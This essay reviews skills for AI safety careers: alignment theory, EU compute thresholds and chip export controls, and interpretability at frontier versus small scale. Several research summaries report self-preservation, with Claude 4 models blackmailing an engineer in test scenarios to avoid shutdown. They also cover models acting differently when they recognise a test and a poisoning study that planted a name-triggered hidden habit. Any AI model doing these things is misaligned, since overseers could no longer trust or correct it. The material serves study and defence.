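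This method requires the ability to invent concrete stories and the discipline to check them. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI system simulated the world atom by atom. Filling in the details exposed a contradiction, because the computer running the simulation would have had to simulate itself. The same problem arose again in a more realistic version, where the system used a simpler model of the world that people still couldn't understand. Christiano compares this to early cryptography, where researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

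The Alignment Research Center's current work looks more like mathematics. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers explains that the centre wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without having to observe a catastrophe in a sample. The post illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 numbers checked do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. The centre's approach starts from 50%, because there is no reason to expect an even count more often than an odd one, and lets each checked number change the estimate only by its own tiny share of the total. This gives about 50.000002%, much nearer the truth. The approach doesn't assume that unseen cases resemble the seen ones, an assumption that a deceptive model could exploit.

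The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly recruits visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. Most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with machine-learning experiments helps but isn't required. In 2023, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* said that the need for a strong theoretical background had grown since the previous round. ARC was more open to beginners than Kosoy's post was, because it also considered people without a research record, but the standard is still high. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone is likely to be a good fit for theory if they could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, had they aimed for it as an undergraduate.

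### Judging theory without experiments

An interpretability researcher can produce a new plot every few minutes. Theorists can also get quick feedback, since a single counterexample may refute an idea in an afternoon, but they may wait years to learn whether a surviving idea is useful. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center expects that nobody will be able to test methods for telling an AI system what to aim for until years from now. Some of the centre's ideas aren't yet precise enough to disprove. For example, it hopes to detect when a model performs well "for the wrong reasons", but nobody has stated this as a well-defined conjecture.

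In the meantime, theorists look for indirect signs of quality. Garrabrant and colleagues support their criterion by showing that many desirable properties follow from it, much as many good properties of ordinary probability follow from the rule that nobody should be able to trap you into a sure loss. This is reasonable evidence that the definition captures something real. But the properties came from intuition, and many hold only in the limit of unbounded computation. The team calls its algorithm "ultimately impractical". Other papers have nevertheless built on the work, including *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls it the crown jewel of its field.

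Another good sign is that a result survives changes in details that shouldn't matter, as FairBot's cooperation survives a change of programming language. Theorists also try their ideas on toy cases. The Alignment Research Center has a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure, and the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. One of its researchers says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". Stating in advance what would count against an agenda is particularly valuable when no experiment is going to provide that evidence.

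Software can now check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory of program games in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They refuted one of Critch and colleagues' published examples and solved one of that group's open problems. The problem was to determine what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each into the other, so they must make opposite choices. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the second cooperates.

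The swap works because the team designed its logical system to treat the two actions symmetrically, so that every proof has a mirror image of the same length. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from that design, but people have to judge whether it is a fair model of anything.

### Does the theory apply to real systems?

Critics object that neural networks don't search for formal proofs about each other, and that two AI systems will rarely see each other's complete code. Christiano considers a similar complaint, that no real network would learn anything as tidy as the models in the failure stories. He replies that powerful systems will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or simple physical modelling, and that a safety method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. This defends negative results better than positive ones, because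 a scheme that succeeds in a simple case may still fail in a real model, as Christiano accepts.

Christiano also makes modest claims for theory in general. He puts the chance of finding a scheme with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thinks it equally likely as not that no big theoretical insights are coming and only experiments will matter. Even if theory succeeds, he expects practical work to require far more effort, and he recommends doing both in parallel.

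Theorists can also respond by making their models more realistic. Duclaux and colleagues replaced full access to the other program's code with partial information. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. They applied the same reasoning to tests of AI systems. A tester who sees only how a model behaves on certain inputs can't deter it from behaving differently elsewhere, unless the model can't tell real inputs from test inputs. Evaluators had already met this problem in models that recognise when someone is testing them, but the theorem identifies the condition that a solution has to meet.

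Experimenters need some of the same skills. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that researchers often misread measurements because of assumptions they don't know they are making, and that finding these assumptions is conceptual work. The misleading probes and benchmarks in earlier sections are examples.

### When AI systems prove the theorems

AI systems now do much of what once made a theorist valuable. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. According to Levine, an automated pipeline already writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs in Duclaux and colleagues' framework. In July 2026 Levine had Anthropic's Claude Fable write open problems in mathematics for AI safety, and it produced about 200 pages in one night. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to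 safety. During this audit, Sol found the gap in Critch's proof and proposed a repair.

When proofs and problems are this easy to produce, choosing the right definitions becomes a larger part of the job. Levine describes a hypothetical tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker would accept the proof, so somebody has to notice the difference. Levine places mathematicians, philosophers and economists at the start of building an AI system, when people decide what it should do and how to measure success.

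Judging relevance is less certain to remain a human speciality, since Levine gave a first round of that to an AI system too. But METR's November 2026 results on tasks that require judgement suggest that models are still weaker at judgement. The Alignment Research Center is still hiring theorists, but it is also preparing for more automation by inviting engineers who could automate its research with AI to express interest. It has no firm plans to hire them.

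## What does technical governance demand that laboratory research does not?

Like theorists, people who write rules for AI have to turn vague worries into exact definitions. A mathematician who finds a counterexample can revise the definition immediately, but a legal definition stays in force until officials change it, and companies may profit from finding loopholes before officials do. Rule-writers also have to explain their choices to ministers, judges and civil servants who have never trained a model.

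### A legal threshold on training compute

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", including evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Officials can't examine every model closely, so they start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as one of the most advanced unless its developer shows otherwise.

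Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, include a quick estimate for some language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

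6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 63% of the threshold. The same model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. The true figure for this model could therefore be as high as 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold. But if the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 14.3 × 10²⁴, the model could be on either side of the threshold. Developers often have to make the estimate before training ends, because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

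A cloud company that rents out chips may know neither P nor D. It can use the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a customer uses five million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved 35% of that speed, the total is 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, but at 60% it is 1.07 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Choosing a believable percentage takes some experience with large training runs.

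The formula can also mislead people who don't know where it comes from. The Commission offers it for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, counting all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, far above the threshold. The training actually takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below it.

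The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the same passage. For a standard dense model, this adds a fraction of roughly n / 12w to the total, where n is the length of the passage in tokens and w is the length of the model's activation vectors. If w is 8,192, a plausible value for a model with 70 billion parameters, passages of 8,192 tokens add about 8%, but passages of 131,072 tokens more than double the total. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines gives a test for when this extra work can be ignored, but the test compares n / 12 with the number of parameters instead of w. Practically every language model passes that test, so the footnote appears to be a mistake. Applying the formula takes only multiplication, but noticing the mistake takes someone who can derive it.

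### What the number misses

Somebody also has to decide which operations count. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't count failed experiments or, when a model is trained to imitate a larger one (distillation), the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore count as small even though it learned much of what it can do from a model that took a great deal of compute to train.

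Even a perfect count would be only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better data and training methods get more ability out of the same compute. The Act allows for this by letting developers argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it. Both require evidence about what the model can do, and therefore the evaluation skills described earlier.

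The thresholds are also judgements. The Commission uses a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". Its working paper proposed 10²² operations, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines raised this to 10²³. To justify the new figure, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight fairly small models. One with 600 million parameters used more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens rather than 3.3 trillion. A threshold based on parameters would have ranked them in the opposite order.

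### The October 2022 chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered chips that had a computing-speed score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992.

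Within months Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the same underlying design and computing speed as the A100, but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so the rule did not cover it. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a 2026 career review, uses this case to show why policymakers need technical staff.

The change might matter little. If the chips in a cluster spend 10% of their time waiting for data from each other, cutting the data rate to two-thirds of the original makes the waiting 50% longer but the whole training run only about 5% longer. Engineers can reduce that delay by having the chips calculate while the data is on its way. A rule-writer needs to know this to see that limiting the data rate was a weak way to restrict the chips. Reuel and colleagues note that the A800 could still handle complex AI tasks and sold very well in China until the United States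 tightened its rules in October 2023. The new rules dropped the data-rate limit.

The episode doesn't prove that the officials lacked hardware knowledge. The original rules were also aimed at supercomputers, which depend heavily on fast connections, and officials may have knowingly accepted a gap to spare ordinary commercial sales. But recognizing that gap would have required hardware knowledge.

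People writing later rules face similar questions. Reuel and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how much efficiency a developer loses by replacing a few powerful chips with many weaker ones, or by training a model across distant sites. If the loss is small, limiting the power of each chip achieves little. A limit strict enough to prevent these workarounds might also cover chips that have nothing to do with large-scale AI. Export rules can also miss chips that never cross a border. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely through cloud services.

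Someone drafting such a rule has to look for the cheapest change to a chip that would escape it, as Nvidia's engineers would. Evaluators do something similar when they check whether a model could cheat the scoring code. A laboratory researcher studying how fast chips exchange data doesn't have to do this, because the chips don't change in response to the published result.

### Research on verification and compute

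Once a rule exists, someone has to check whether companies follow it. *Position Paper* (2024), which Reuel co-wrote, argues that governments' plans often rely on technical tools that don't exist yet. For example, regulators can't reliably confirm what a developer reports about a large training run.

One such tool might check where an exported chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. But this works only if nobody can extract the key and put it in a computer closer to the server. So the tool needs hardware engineers to protect the key as well as cryptographers to design the signature.

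Reuel and colleagues match the open problems they identify to researchers' backgrounds. They list chip location under cryptography and hardware engineering, and tamper-resistant hardware under hardware engineering alone. They list verifying what a chip has been computing under five fields: cryptography, hardware engineering, cybersecurity, software engineering and machine-learning theory. 80,000 Hours says people doing this kind of research need many of the same skills as AI safety researchers. In practice, that means specialist knowledge of at least one of these fields.

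Governance researchers also have to plan for customers who want to avoid detection. Cloud companies already collect general data on how customers use their chips, and might use it to recognise large training runs. A customer could try to hide a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations by splitting it equally among three companies, each of which would see only 4 × 10²⁴. If the companies pool their records to catch this, they may expose other customers' private information. A laboratory researcher can usually inspect the code and logs directly, but a verification researcher has to convince a suspicious outsider while revealing as little as possible.

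### Advice to officials

Advisers need less technical depth. According to 80,000 Hours, they should understand how developers build AI systems and be able to follow machine-learning papers, but they don't need to know how to train a frontier model. Most decision-makers are capable generalists who want someone to explain what a compute threshold means in practice or why model weights are hard to secure.

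Suppose an official asks whether the EU's extra duties apply to the model with 70 billion parameters. A useful adviser might say that training took a little under two-thirds of the compute at which the duties normally begin, and that ordinary estimation errors wouldn't change the answer. The adviser would add that compute measures the effort put into training rather than how dangerous the model is, and that the Commission can still impose the duties if the model proves as capable as the most advanced ones. Replying only "6.3 × 10²⁴" would be correct but wouldn't help the official, and "no, it's under the threshold" would leave out these qualifications.

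Technical advisers also have to translate policy goals into technical requirements. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) describes policymakers setting goals and technical experts working out which ways of reaching them are feasible. If an official wants companies to "test dangerous models before release", the adviser has to ask which models count, who does the testing, what access the testers get, and what happens after a bad result. Some of these questions are political, and a good adviser returns them to the official instead of quietly settling them in a technical definition.

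80,000 Hours gives political and bureaucratic skills the same weight as technical ones for policy jobs. In late-2025 interviews, employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, and which regulatory mechanisms are available. These employers saw the combination of policy knowledge and direct government experience as the main skills gap.

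Reading can fill part of that gap, such as learning which US department controls chip exports. It's much harder to learn from a book when an agency is open to a proposal, whose objection could stop it, or how to work with people across party lines. According to MATS, people pick this up through internships and mentoring inside government. The employers also said that successful candidates could build relationships with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and keep going through frustrating processes. They thought placements in policymaking were far more useful than policy projects completed in isolation.

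This evidence is thin. Fewer of the 23 interviews dealt with governance than with technical work, and MATS doesn't say how many. If only six did, three employers with the same complaint would be half the sample. The examples are also American, so they don't show what an adviser in Brussels or London most needs to learn. The basic finding is still plausible, because even an adviser who understands chips perfectly won't change a rule by sending a memo to the wrong agency.

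### Standards and audit

Standards bodies write technical documents that laws and contracts often rely on. These documents specify things like how to measure a risk or what a test report must contain. Members have to reach broad agreement, so a standards expert needs to be able to negotiate as well as know the subject. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has advertised for an AI standards coordinator to defend its technical positions in standards meetings. It assesses applicants on artificial intelligence, on influencing and negotiating, and on planning and evaluating.

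Applicants can qualify through either computer science or social science, but both routes require experience of technical research or development involving AI. At the lower of the job's two grades, NIST accepts people who have never done consensus work if they are open to it. The higher grade requires experience of leading consensus groups or representing an organisation in them.

The University of Maryland advertised a more junior post supporting NIST's standards work. It requires a master's degree in computer science or equivalent experience, practical work with at least two machine-learning systems, familiarity with governance guidelines, and strong writing. Someone who has built two systems will notice when a draft clause requires a record that developers don't normally keep, even if they haven't published new research.

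Auditors apply standards and laws to particular companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites specialists who can audit systems against legal requirements, find the gaps and plan how to fix them. An audit differs from a research project because the company may dispute the findings, so an auditor has to keep evidence that others can check and apply the same test to every company. Under the AI Act, which the Office enforces, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so companies have good reason to look for errors in an audit.

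The Commission expected to fill about 40 posts during 2027, subject to budget. Its technology specialists can come from ten areas, including AI safety, security, computing infrastructure, social science and forecasting. For these posts, regulatory experience is an asset but not a requirement, and the ability to explain technical ideas clearly is one of the qualities the Commission looks for. That seems to conflict with what MATS heard, but the same call also recruits lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to work alongside the specialists. The lawyers need two or three years' relevant experience, depending on their degree. Such an office can spread the skills across a team, while a think tank with five employees may need one person to have most of them.

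Such teams still need enough technical people. Before the AI Office gained its full enforcement powers in August 2026, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Government testing

Government testers need much the same technical depth as evaluators elsewhere. The US centre, CAISSI, is part of NIST and tests American and foreign models, sometimes before release. Its job advertisements use its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For its frontier assessment team, NIST has required at least a year of fairly senior experience in technical AI research or in building software. Applicants can't qualify through education alone. The job includes running evaluations, building the software for them and explaining the results to government.

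NIST has required candidates for a research scientist post on another of the centre's teams to have an advanced understanding of generative AI, peer-reviewed publications and experience of running rigorous studies from start to finish. The scientist would study how organisations use AI in practice and explain the findings to both specialists and non-technical decision-makers.

Testing models for a government also requires knowing about the threats it worries about. NIST advertised for someone on its cyber team to connect tests of hacking ability with the methods real attackers use. A model might score well on hacking puzzles but be little help with the slow parts of a real attack, and someone who has only built benchmarks could easily miss that.

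The UK's AI Security Institute has separate application processes for technical and other roles. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test or technical interview, and then have two to four interviews. Other applicants have the interviews and sometimes a presentation or take-home task. The institute looks for "bridge-builders" in both groups. In one engineering advertisement, it said that applicants needn't be researchers but should be able to turn researchers' vague requirements into engineering plans, which is also a kind of translation, but between two technical groups.

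Government work has conditions unrelated to skill. The US centre employs only American citizens. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but has stricter rules for other roles. Some jobs also require security clearance. Qualified people may also find no vacancies. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, stated that none of the centre's six teams was hiring.

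### Where are modest credentials enough?

According to 80,000 Hours, people with a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning often find that policymakers in Washington value their knowledge highly. The claim is about governance work in general, but it fits advisory jobs best, because an office with no technical staff gains a lot from its first technical hire. Even in those jobs, having valued knowledge doesn't by itself make someone qualified. The review also recommends becoming known for a particular subject, for example by publishing a substantial and widely read analysis, which most new graduates haven't done.

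In standards work, a bachelor's degree can meet the technical requirement. NIST's coordinator post accepts one in computer science, though applicants also need relevant work experience, and the senior grade requires a record of representing others in negotiations. A bachelor's degree is least likely to be enough for research on verification, because it doesn't normally teach someone to protect a chip's secret key from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory.

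Government testing jobs show why credential requirements should be considered separately from skill requirements. The frontier assessment job doesn't require a degree, so a self-taught engineer with the right experience could meet its requirements. But it requires substantial experience, which a degree can't replace. The research scientist job doesn't require a degree either, but it does require publications, which few people without research training have.

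Credentials can also qualify someone for only part of a job. A computer science graduate can explain the EU's compute threshold to a minister after a few days' reading. If the minister then asks for a rule on chips, the graduate has to predict how a chip designer will respond to each limit, and should know to consult a hardware engineer before drafting the rule.

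## When does safety research need frontier-scale engineering, and when is a small model enough?

Few safety researchers train, or even load, models as large as those the EU's compute threshold is meant to cover. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single GPU. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so anyone running it has to split it across several GPUs.

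Researchers who use small models mostly need to design experiments well and run many of them quickly. Those who work on the largest models also need distributed computing skills, to divide one calculation among many machines, and at a big company they need to be able to work in a large shared codebase.

### Collecting three billion activations

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company prepared to train a sparse autoencoder (the concept-finding network described earlier) on Kimi K2 Thinking. For smaller models, tens of millions of activation vectors are enough. Thirty million vectors from GPT-2 Small, each with 768 two-byte numbers, take up 46 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. For Kimi, Goodfire collected vectors at one layer for three billion tokens. Even compressed, they filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

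At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken 30 million seconds, or 347 days. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens a second on one node, a server with eight GPUs, which gives

3,000,000,000 / 14,000 ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 hours.

The work took about six hours on ten nodes running in parallel. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

The speed came from SGLang, a free inference server, meaning software that runs a model for many users at once. SGLang keeps the GPUs busy by rearranging the text it processes, which makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. Suppose it handles six tokens at a time and receives document A, with eight tokens, and document B, with four:

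| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 | Row 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 |
| Second pass | A7 | A8 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |

Document A was too long for one pass, so the server split it and filled the remaining space with document B. Someone who assumed that each pass held one document would label B1 as part of A. To get the labels right, the code has to record where each piece starts, and then calculate

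position in document = position of the piece's first token + row − piece's first row.

B's piece starts at row 3 with token 1, so row 5 holds token 1 + 5 − 3 = 3.

Splitting the model across eight GPUs adds another difficulty. Each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs then add their parts together. For example, if two GPUs computed (2, 1) and (3, −1), the full output would be (5, 0). Code that saves the vectors before the addition gets only partial results, while saving them afterwards on every GPU produces identical copies. Goodfire saved them just after the addition, so that it never had to combine partial results itself.

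Labelling mistakes can easily go unnoticed. An autoencoder is trained only on the vectors, so training would go normally even if every label were wrong. The error would show up only when a researcher read the passages where some latent was largest and found words with nothing in common, and even then they might blame the autoencoder.

Goodfire's engineers also saved effort by not supporting the slower mode in which a model writes new text one token at a time, since they needed activations only for text they already had. Sending the activations straight from the GPUs to disk would have stalled the model, so they copied them to spare GPU memory first and let separate processes move them from there. These decisions required systems engineering and a clear idea of what the researchers would do with the data.

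Goodfire could use the finished autoencoder to steer Kimi's written reasoning as the model produced it. The company gives examples but no comparison with simpler methods, so the case is better evidence about the engineering than about the autoencoder's value.

Anthropic ran into similar problems earlier, when it moved from autoencoders that fit on one GPU to versions for its commercial models. Strad, a blogger who summarised a discussion among the company's interpretability researchers, writes that shuffling the data became a bottleneck. The data has to be in random order because an autoencoder that sees thousands of vectors in a row from the same document may learn patterns that come from the order. A researcher can shuffle a few gigabytes in memory with one line of code, but Anthropic had petabytes. A machine that reads a gigabyte per second needs more than 11 days to read one petabyte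 (a million gigabytes). One standard solution for a petabyte is to send each vector to one of 10,000 files at random, then shuffle each 100-gigabyte file in memory, with many machines sharing the work.

The team put up with slow shuffling for a while and then redesigned it. According to Strad, the researchers stressed judging which code they would throw away and which they would keep. Polishing a script for a single experiment wastes time, but a slow shuffle delays every later experiment.

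Developers also have to protect their frontier models from theft. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* describes building a secure environment in which researchers can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models. Applicants need significant experience with secure, scalable systems but no research experience. Someone studying an open-weight model doesn't have to worry about theft.

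### What small models can settle

Some questions require dozens of training runs that differ in only one respect, which small models make practical. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmless data can make poisoned data more dangerous. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

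Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't produce this effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on those lists can't tell whether the German habit belongs to the number task or to the name, and associates it with the task. Ordinary conversations don't involve that task, so the habit never appears. The clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simple statistical model, the share of the habit that the fine-tuned copy shows when it sees the name is

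L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants themselves, so the resemblance to the measured 0% and 72% doesn't test the theory.

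The experiment shows that a company can't always find dangerous data by testing each data set separately, and one counterexample is enough to establish that, whatever the size of the model. It doesn't establish how often the effect occurs in frontier training, because Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. Even on small models, the result depended on the amounts of data. With 50,000 poisoned examples, a small Gemma model learned the habit without any clean data.

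Small models also work well for testing many possible fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The target models had about two to seven billion parameters, and each attempt took roughly 30 minutes of training on one GPU, so the agents could try about 150 methods per problem using about 75 hours of GPU time.

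For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For a model with seven billion parameters, that would mean about 33 billion, a thirtieth the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems those researchers worked on, though the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

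All of this depended on tests that quickly show whether a fix has worked. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. Studying those failures will take long, expensive runs, and a search through 150 half-hour attempts would miss them.

### Findings that needed a company's own training records

Researchers sometimes want to know why a particular company's model behaves as it does. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. Anyone could count goblins in the replies, but OpenAI could also see which settings users had chosen. A "Nerdy" personality option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average,

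(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as any other response.

OpenAI then compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the data sets examined. The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many creature words in the data it had used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. An academic could use a small model to show that a rewarded habit can spread this way, but only OpenAI could trace this habit to this reward, because outsiders had neither the reward scores nor the training data.

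*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used similar access to study why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training might have encouraged this by accident, or it might have failed to teach the models what to do when acting on their own. Kutasov and colleagues retrained the company's models with different data and tracked their behaviour through reinforcement learning. Behaviour improved during that stage even without their changes, which suggested that the cause was a gap in the training rather than a harmful reward. Nearly all of the relevant safety data had been ordinary chats.

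Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the model's responses in the transcripts also discussed its values and ethical reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and mostly fine-tuned them on written examples because that was quicker than reinforcement learning. They later applied the fixes to large training runs. Outsiders lacked access to Anthropic's base models, data and training environments, which a bigger cluster would not have given them. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other companies may get different results with the same methods.

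### When small results don't carry over

The clearest failure comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which may be wrong. They measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.97 would mean the strong model scored 79.4%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion.

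The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. The method corrects doubtful labels by checking which of two answers the strong model prefers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help much. The team suspects it could have measured the preferences better. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it and 0.93 for another method, which might have done better on Sonnet 4.

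Model size may not have been the main problem. With the same model, another of the agents' methods recovered 75% of the gap on maths problems but made results worse on coding problems. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. A method can depend on a quirk of one data set or model, and moving to production usually changes both.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by running a new search on the large model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the model's safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. That is a strong result for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimising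 for the audit that produced these figures, while Anthropic's full training has many other aims, so the full training's advantage is probably larger than seven percentage points.

How methods compare can change even with a modest increase in model size. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares ways of choosing fine-tuning data, first on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and then on one with seven billion. Those that did well on the smaller model mostly did well on the larger one. But two that scored 42.2 and 36.3 on the smaller model scored 51.9 and 51.8 on the larger one, so a researcher who dropped the weaker one after the first test would have lost an option that was nearly as good on the larger model.

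Poor tuning can also make small models seem less informative than they are. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained many small language models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At four million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result. At 134 million, 28.1% did. The chance that at least one of four random tries comes close is therefore

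1 − (1 − 0.079)⁴ ≈ 28% for the smaller model, and

1 − (1 − 0.281)⁴ ≈ 73% for the larger one.

A researcher who tries only four hyperparameter settings at each model size will usually put the smaller model at a disadvantage, and may wrongly conclude that an idea works only at scale. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 settings per size before their small models accurately predicted the performance of larger ones. That is practical, since the smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU. But they studied changes to the model, while much safety research is about training data, which they expect to need other techniques.

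### Renting and sharing the hardware

In 2024 a commenter on Casper's *EIS XIII*, a critique of Anthropic's autoencoder research, pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but not the large-scale one. Open-weight models as large as Kimi K2 Thinking have partly changed that, but few groups have engineers who could do what Goodfire did.

Hosted training services reduce the need for such engineers. With Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, a researcher writes the training procedure in ordinary Python and the company runs it on its own cluster, but the researcher still has to understand the procedure. *Allspark* (2026), a study of how weak models can improve stronger ones, cites Tinker's documentation on importance sampling, a correction used in reinforcement learning. The copy of a model that wrote an answer may be slightly out of date by the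 time training uses the answer. Importance sampling adjusts for this by weighting each token by its probability under the new copy divided by its probability under the old one. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the token counts 1.5 times. A researcher who inverts the fraction will get a worse model even if the cluster runs without errors.

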